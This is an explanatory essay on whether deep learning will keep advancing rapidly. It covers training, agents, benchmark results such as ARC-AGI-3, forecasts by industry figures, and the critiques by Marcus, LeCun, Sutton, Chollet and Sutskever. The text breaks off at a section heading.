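# Will deep learning keep advancing rapidly? Evidence, expectations and the dispute over hype

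## What the claim says, and what a reader needs to know first

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers train a large neural network on data until it does a task well enough, instead of writing out rules for the task. AI has advanced mainly in this way since 2012, and the resulting products have spread fast. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

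Many researchers, investors and company leaders expect deep learning to keep advancing rapidly, and some expect it to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary. Critics say much of this is hype. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from early 2025, lists their usual reasons: high company valuations despite low revenue, test scores that may only reflect training for the test, basic mistakes by AI systems, and earlier technologies, such as the metaverse, that fell short of what their promoters promised. People in this dispute are often arguing about different claims, and telling those claims apart takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

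### How engineers build a model

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Text or an image goes in as numbers. Each layer is made up of units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and an offset. It applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, one neuron computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights w and offsets b of all the neurons are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them.

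Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A program measures how far each output is from the right one, works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies what the network should look for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Most leading models share a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives extra weight to the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

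The first and broadest stage of training a language model is pretraining. Developers gather text and other data from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and train the model to predict what comes next, such as the next word in a sentence. To do this well over billions or trillions of examples, the model has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and how arguments run. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and by early 2026 a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Error falls in a regular way as models, data and computation grow, and researchers express this pattern in formulas called scaling laws. As the United Nations panel points out, however, fluent text is easier to produce than factual text, and a model can present an invention, or "hallucination", as smoothly as a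 fact.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which matters a great deal for the present dispute. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, the host Rob Wiblin explains that the model makes many attempts at a problem and an automatic check picks out those that succeeded or made progress. Training then makes whatever led to them more likely. The check might compare a number with the known answer to a maths problem, or run code against a set of tests. Since no person has to read the attempts, a company can run vast numbers of them.

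This method suits checkable tasks, whose results a program can judge quickly. Wiblin gives this as the main reason AI has improved faster at coding than at almost anything else, though companies also push hardest on coding because programmers are expensive and better coding helps with AI research itself. It is hard to build an automatic reward for messy tasks. A chief executive's decisions, for example, may take months or years to show their effects, and even then nobody may be able to say whether they were right.

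Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. A developer can get better answers by using more computation in training or at inference. At inference, this usually means having the model write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps cost money every time someone asks a question, whereas a company pays for training once.

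### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or a command line, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and stops. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software (which engineers call scaffolding or a harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. This continues until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

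In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The agent read the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to light each key and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. A chatbot could have offered advice, but an agent can inspect the apps, write the code and correct its course along the way. It can also make a long chain of mistakes while nobody is watching.

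### Benchmarks, and the strongest models in December 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers and outside testers run different models on it and compare the results. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists 96.0% on GPQA Diamond for that model and 94.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap too small to mean much. Partly to get around saturation, the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

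In December 2026 the strongest public models, or frontier models, are Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and a sister model, Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level on that index with Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it poor at software engineering. They judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four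 others on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to work at a computer. When he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by W. H. Auden, he and other AI models found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless, and Fable 5.2 did not detect the problem.

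### Four claims in one

The statement that deep learning will keep advancing rapidly can mean at least four things:

1. Test scores will keep rising fast.
2. General ability will rise with the scores.
3. The effects on work and the economy will be large and will come soon.
4. AGI is near.

Each needs its own evidence. Test scores can rise without a matching rise in general ability if companies train their models for the tests, or if test writers favour whatever is easy to grade. *AI Snake Oil*, a book CFG cites, gives the example of a model that may do brilliantly on the bar exam, even though answering exam questions is not what lawyers do all day.

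Ability can also rise for some time before it has a visible economic effect. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models against the checklists that Epoch AI would apply to a human colleague's work. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. Work of that quality still saves some effort, but a person has to find and fix the faults. A model saves more effort when it meets the whole standard for a task. Hong and colleagues had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If automation generally happens this way, steady gains in ability could have little visible effect for a while and then a large effect at once.

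Large economic effects don't depend on AGI either. Wiblin thinks the industry might earn back its spending on data centres if revenue keeps growing at its recent pace for another couple of years, even without superintelligence. Someone could reasonably expect AI to change office work within five years and still think AGI is far off.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how far apart claims about scores and claims about AGI can be. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tries to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.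 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. With the second harness and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels.

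Anyone who predicted in May that scores would rise fast was right. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly does not. A person could take that reasoning further than ARC Prize did and argue that such games leave out most of what makes intellectual work hard. They could then consistently accept that scores will keep climbing at this pace and reject the claim that AGI is near, though they may turn out to be wrong.

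### Hype and the opposite error

Hype is a public claim that goes beyond the capability demonstrated at the time. The speaker's motive does not matter, and the claim may later come true. A forecast is hype only when the speaker presents it as already established.

The ARC-AGI-3 result shows fairly clearly how an inflated claim and a large real advance can occur together, which is one reason arguments about hype are so seldom resolved. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score, which many outlets, including TNW, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the older model earned its 7.8% in the standard harness, while the 99.9% came from a different set-up, which OpenAI disclosed in a footnote on its launch page. In the standard harness, the new model scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump.

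Sceptics can make the opposite error and deny a capability that already exists or soon will. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, Karpathy had tried the newest coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

Expert consensus can become outdated just as quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. By September GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best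 bound of 240. The list may have been a fair description of the systems of 2025, but its entry on novel insight was out of date after about half a year.

A reader can test claims from enthusiasts and sceptics the same way, by comparing what they predicted for a given date with what had happened by then. A usable claim names a measure, a level and a deadline. Optimism about AI exceeded results in several earlier waves, but that history settles little about the present one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* applies the test to a survey in which people predicted the best benchmark scores of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

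## The case that rapid progress will continue

People who expect fast progress mostly reason from what has happened in AI since about 2012. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Over the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that researchers build from their own knowledge of a problem.
2. Several such methods are improving AI models at the same time: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools for agents.
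3. Models have passed one predicted barrier after another without the new idea that critics thought they needed.
4. AI now helps to build AI.

Optimists conclude that AI's abilities will keep improving rapidly for at least several more years. Many also make the separate claim that AGI will arrive in that time.

### General methods and more computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in field after field. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then the gains level off, and a cruder method that uses far more computation overtakes their program.

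The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they took the result badly. The same thing happened some 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision followed a similar path.

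Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computing power they have now, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of it.

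Deep learning is a learning method, so Sutton's essay counts in its favour. But the essay favours whichever general method makes the best use of computation, not a particular design, and that method could turn out to be a successor to today's language models. The essay also gives no dates.

### Four drivers that share the same chips

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied this kind of reasoning to current models in the charity's March 2025 article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. He names four drivers of recent progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking at inference, and better scaffolding for agents.

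In 2024 many people thought that the gains from pretraining were running out. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to turn an existing model, GPT-4o, into a reasoning model called o1. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than random guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but o1 got 70% of them right, about as many as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. Pretraining also continued to produce gains. Todd points to Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model that was well ahead of the previous trend, most likely because of a much larger pretraining run.

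Inference compute has grown enormously. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about one human minute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Its models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on it, which Todd estimates is equivalent to roughly a thousand years of human thought.

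A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make it much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰, which is about 12% when p is 0.9 and about 82% when p is 0.99. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so the formula is too simple, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can make a frustrating agent worth using. Wiblin gives much the same explanation for why coding agents suddenly became useful in December 2025.

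Gains from different drivers can also build on each other in a single model. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks, the base model completed 5% of them and the version OpenAI released after further training completed 20%. By mid-2024, better training, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40%, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner.

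These four drivers are only partly independent, though optimists sometimes call them independent. When one method yields less progress, another can replace it, as happened in 2024. But all four need chips and skilled researchers, so a shortage of either would slow them all at once.

### The barriers that fell

Aschenbrenner's favourite example is MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school maths competitions. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. Its creators wrote that just making models bigger would be an impractical way to get strong results, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best score reached 50% within about a year and passed 90% by 2024.

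Todd's example is a prediction by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. (Answering a question about a table is a good deal easier than handling one, but LeCun had chosen the example.)

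Coding agents are the most recent case. During 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would stay unreliable until models could keep learning on the job or their design changed in some other major way. When agents did become useful, Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. The best explanation he had heard was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had worked again.

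How much this record proves depends on what counts as a new idea. Having a model write out its steps was a change of method, and Situational Awareness itself rates it as worth more than a tenfold increase in computation on mathematics and reasoning problems. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason was a bigger change. The creators of MATH had asked for new algorithms, and they could fairly reply that these methods qualify. The record better supports the weaker claim that researchers found the missing ideas sooner than critics expected, and that those ideas were fairly simple.

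A list of barriers that deep learning has overcome also omits those that remain. Todd says two of the biggest weaknesses of current systems are that they cannot learn much from small amounts of data and do not continually update their parameters from experience.

### Why the trend should last

A past trend supports a forecast only if its causes will persist. Aschenbrenner's essay is the boldest on this point, since its argument requires little more than belief in "straight lines on a graph". He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training computation had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic progress added about as much again. Together they multiply "effective" computation by 10 each year, or by 10,000 over four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was nearer 100,000, so he expected growth to speed up slightly. Kannegieter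 (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner did see one way the trend could break, which was that developers were running out of internet text. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one large archive of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He admitted that progress might stall, but guessed that companies would get past the problem. He based this guess on an idea about how models might learn rather than on the trend itself, drawing partly on the Go program AlphaGo, which first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. It was a good guess, because with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, developers can now have a model generate solutions, keep the correct ones and use them to train the next model.

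The cause Sutton offers, the falling price of computation, accounts for less than half of the recent growth in training computation. In 80,000 Hours' breakdown, training computation grew about fourfold a year because spending rose 2.5 times, chips became 1.3 times faster and adapting them to AI work added another factor of 1.3 (2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2). Better chips alone would have increased it about 1.7 times a year. The rest came from spending, which cannot keep multiplying at that rate for long. Todd expects the growth to last until at least 2028 and to run into bottlenecks around 2030.

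Todd's own explanation is that AI researchers notice when a driver of progress starts to give diminishing returns and look for another. In recent years they have found one every year or two, and something as fundamental as the transformer about once a decade. He therefore expects at least one new driver by 2030, provided that computing power and research talent keep growing. This is a real mechanism, but he infers it from only a few cases.

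AI might relieve the shortage of talent by helping to build AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to company figures that Wiblin cites, Claude writes 80% of the code adopted at Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But writing code is only one part of AI research, and a company with a million automated researchers would still have to divide its chips among them. Forecasts for the next two years don't depend on AI relieving the talent shortage. Its help matters more after 2030, when growth in money and staff may no longer be enough to sustain rapid progress.

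The optimists' case therefore depends most on a premise that the usual list leaves out, that computing power and research effort will keep growing and that this growth will keep making AI more capable. The premise could fail in two ways. Investment or chip production could slow before AI can do much of the research itself, which would slow progress too, perhaps for years. Or companies could keep adding chips and staff for a year or two while AI's broad ability stayed flat and no new driver of progress appeared. One disappointing model would not be enough to show that this second failure had happened. It would damage the optimists' case more than the first, because the rest of the case depends on more computing power producing more ability.

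### Where the optimists differ

Some optimists think that steady improvements to today's methods will probably be enough. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected this to come from scaling up and removing obvious handicaps, such as the lack of long-term memory. In January 2026, Amodei said that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 that "We are, like, in the singularity now", as 80,000 Hours records. The singularity is a supposed point at which technological change runs away from human control or understanding. Altman's singularity remark is the hardest of these claims to test because he specified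 no measure or level.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks one or two further breakthroughs may still be needed, but his dates are hardly later. In October 2026 he said he expected AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year (澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026)). According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. In April Hassabis had called computing power the biggest bottleneck, so he too expects progress to depend on more computing power as well as new ideas.

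Todd falls between these positions. He thinks the present drivers of progress will bring large gains whatever happens, and that a new one will probably emerge. He puts the chance of AI with transformative effects in the next few years at very roughly 40%, but says his estimate can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He considers the company leaders too optimistic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI will become able to take over the work of programmers between about 2027 and 2030, and will beat human experts at almost all intellectual tasks one to three years later.

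They also disagree about how sudden the change will be. Amodei said in June 2026 that AI follows a smooth exponential curve and will not abruptly explode, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI一直指数增长，不会突然爆发，监管不要一惊一乍*. Todd thinks automated research could pack three to five years of progress into less than one, and Aschenbrenner thought a decade of algorithmic progress might fit into a year. Amodei has also said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reads as a reminder that even a superintelligent AI would face physical bottlenecks.

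The similar dates are weaker evidence than they look, because these people are largely watching the same trends. If scaling stopped producing gains, Amodei's condition would fail, while Hassabis could still expect a breakthrough to restart progress.

### Whether the optimists believe it because it pays

Company leaders have an interest in the claim because it helps them raise money and sell their products, which is a good reason to give their word less weight. The same is true of Aschenbrenner, who launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

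Many people who don't sell AI hold similar views. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that transformative AI arriving within one to four years was consistent with existing trends (quoted by Wiblin). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that many readers accused him of believing company hype, and concludes that he had expected too little. His charity has a different kind of stake, since it urges people to work on AI risk and short timelines make that work more urgent.

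Some people who profit from AI progress want it to slow down. "We need to slow down," Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told CBS News in September 2026. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build ways to manage the pace of development. This is evidence against the view that predictions of rapid progress are only a sales pitch, though perhaps not strong evidence in Amodei's case, because a warning about a product's power also advertises the product, and Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models. The employees' statement is harder to explain as marketing, because many of them would presumably lose money if their employers slowed down.

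A speaker's motives matter only for claims that people have to take on trust. Anyone can check a published proof or test a public model on new problems. The charge of self-interest is strongest against the claim that AI now helps to build AI, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, including surveys of their own staff.

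## The case that deep learning lacks something essential

Optimists expect more computing power and research effort to keep making AI more capable. Technical sceptics mostly agree that this will happen, up to a point. But they think AGI needs abilities that any toddler has and that today's methods will not produce. They disagree among themselves about which abilities are missing, and about whether the remedy is a different kind of deep learning or something besides deep learning.

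### Interpolation and the case for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been making one version of this argument since 1997, when he trained small neural networks to output the same number they were given. The networks received numbers in binary, so 7 switched on the input units for 4, 2 and 1. Marcus trained them only on even numbers. They could then copy even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number, even with more units or layers. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14.

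This happened because the unit for 1 is always off in an even number, so the networks learned to keep that output off. The training data contained no counterexamples, but a person would have guessed the general rule. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, concluded that networks interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond the region those examples cover. He listed ten limits of deep learning and traced many of them to this one, including its need for large amounts of data and how easily people can fool it.

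Marcus proposes adding symbols to deep learning. A symbolic program applies a rule to a variable whatever its value, so an instruction to return x works as well for 15 as for 14. In an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued for hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems, in which a network recognises patterns and a symbolic component reasons and plans. One of his examples was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus also compared hybrids to the human mind's mix of fast reflexes and slow deliberation.

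Marcus predicts that networks, however large, will do well on problems similar to their training data and break down on problems less like it. Several of his 2018 examples are out of date. He defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21, and pointed out that people can use the word at once, while deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. Today's models can learn such a word from a one-sentence definition. He also thought scarcely anyone knew how to apply deep learning to questions like how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes, but people now routinely ask chatbots such questions. His general prediction is harder to test, because there is so much training data that almost any problem a model solves might closely resemble something in it.

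By 2026 Marcus was pointing to AI's successes as support for his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he used that phrase to describe Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file of conventional if-then logic with 486 branch points, and Marcus credits such symbolic code, not scaling, for the agent's quality. ARC Prize later observed that GPT-6 Astra, while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, kept a compact symbolic record of how each one worked, such as the orientation of a hub and the lengths of its mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

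Marcus is probably right that symbols help with unfamiliar problems, but it is less clear that engineers have to build them in. Astra far outscored its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 even in the same standard harness, so conventional code around the model cannot explain the difference. Little is public about Astra's design, but if a network learned through training to write those symbolic notes, deep learning can acquire some of what Marcus thought had to be added from outside.

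Purpose-built hybrids can still outperform purely neural systems on narrow tasks. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robot study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid solved a three-block puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid's designers built it for that kind of puzzle, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each problem needs.

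### World models

Yann LeCun's early prediction about objects on tables failed, but he has since committed his career to a broader version of the same idea. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company builds world models, systems that predict what will happen in their surroundings, including the results of their own actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

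LeCun argues that language is unusually easy to predict. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video, in which each leaf on a tree might move in countless ways. A system that tries to predict every pixel uses most of its resources on details that don't matter. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Yet no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

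LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out an alternative called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. An encoder E turns the present scene x and a later scene y into short lists of numbers. A predictor P then tries to guess the second list from the first and the action a taken in between. In simplified form, training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

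Because the system predicts E(y) rather than y itself, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the car. The encoder could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same list, which would carry no information about the scene, so training has to prevent this. To plan, the system would run possible actions through the predictor and choose the ones with the best expected outcome.

LeCun therefore predicts that language models will not give us a robot that can do an unfamiliar household job without special training, or a car that learns as fast as a teenager. The teenager has a head start of about 16 years spent watching how things move. LeCun's point is roughly that this watching built a world model, so the driving lessons only had to add to it. The failure of his earlier prediction suggests that text contains more about the physical world than he thought, though we can't tell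 from that whether it contains enough to act on.

### Learning from experience

Optimists often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models depend on human-written text and that he expected methods that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another case of a method that relies on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

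A language model learns what a person would probably say next. Sutton wants a system that predicts what will happen if it acts, then acts, and adjusts itself when the result differs from its prediction. The system needs a goal in the world, because without one no action is better than any other. Animals learn this way without anyone showing them the right answers, and Sutton thinks that researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

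His description fits pretraining better than today's training as a whole. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model's output does have consequences, because its code passes or fails tests. But this learning normally stops before release. The parameters then stay fixed, so the model can repeat a mistake unless someone includes a correction in its input.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. One obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if a model learned separately from each customer, its developer would have to store and safety-test a version for each one. Companies get around this by letting agents keep notes. Notes worked well enough for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are short and have definite rules. If Sutton is right, a model will not improve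 over six months in a job the way a new employee does, because much of what the employee learns is never written down.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to how people judge intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and the difficulty of the new task. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. For example, a chess program can beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts.

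DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, shows how much data deep learning can need. Before it practised against itself, it learned to imitate human play from 971,000 games. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play, far more than any human professional needs.

Chollet's theory predicts that models will struggle with simple problems they have not practised, even while they pass professional exams. He thought the industry was so absorbed in language models that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark revisited in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 seriously challenges this pessimism. Whether it satisfies Chollet's definition depends on how much the model practised similar games in training, which outsiders do not know.

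Ilya Sutskever is harder to dismiss as an outsider because he helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought a second age of research was beginning, with much bigger computers. Scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But high-quality text is finite, and Sutskever didn't believe that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything.

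Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, except that models practise even more. He thought a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He expected models to keep making odd mistakes in ordinary work despite good test scores, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

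### Reliability

Several of these sceptics also predict that models will stay too unreliable to work without supervision. LeCun's argument for this is that errors compound from token to token, as they do from step to step in a long task. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error the model couldn't recover from, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

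Longer reasoning has usually improved answers, whereas it would make them worse if the argument were sound. Most errors can therefore be corrected.

Marcus's argument about reliability has held up better. Training data covers common situations much more thoroughly than unusual ones, so failures should be concentrated in the unusual ones. His 2022 example was a Tesla that could not handle a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, still called AI systems poor at following instructions in November, while allowing that they might be improving. Rare failures are tolerable in a photo search, but in a car or a hospital somebody has to keep checking the system, which removes much of the saving.

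### Falling short is not the same as stalling

The claim that language models alone will not reach AGI could be true even if progress stayed fast for a decade, because it is about what they can eventually achieve. The prediction that deep learning will stall is about the next few years, and would be false if models kept getting better at a good pace. Sutskever made the difference explicit after his interview, when he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would continue to be missing.

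Marcus has made both claims. In his 2018 paper, he said that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and he opened with a remark by Chollet that vision and speech had already reached diminishing returns. In the Nautilus essay, he suggested that scaling might be near that point too. He later complained on X that people misremember the essay, which he says only argued that scaling language models would not lead to AGI. It did argue that, but it also suggested a slowdown. He takes a more considered position in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, where he grants that language models have at least a little room left to improve and says the real dispute is whether that is enough.

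LeCun makes neither claim about deep learning as a whole, because the JEPA he proposes is itself a neural network. The label "language model" is also getting less exact, now that leading systems handle images, use tools and learn from rewards. A sceptic could always say that whatever succeeded was no longer a pure language model, so the claim means little unless someone specifies in advance which changes would make a system something else.

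The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) presented this as support for LeCun. The result supports his view that scaling is not enough, but respondents could give that answer and still expect rapid progress. The survey also predates useful coding agents. And researchers who believe in today's methods may be more likely to join AI companies, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Barfield, which would leave a more sceptical group in universities.

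### Useful agents came without the missing pieces

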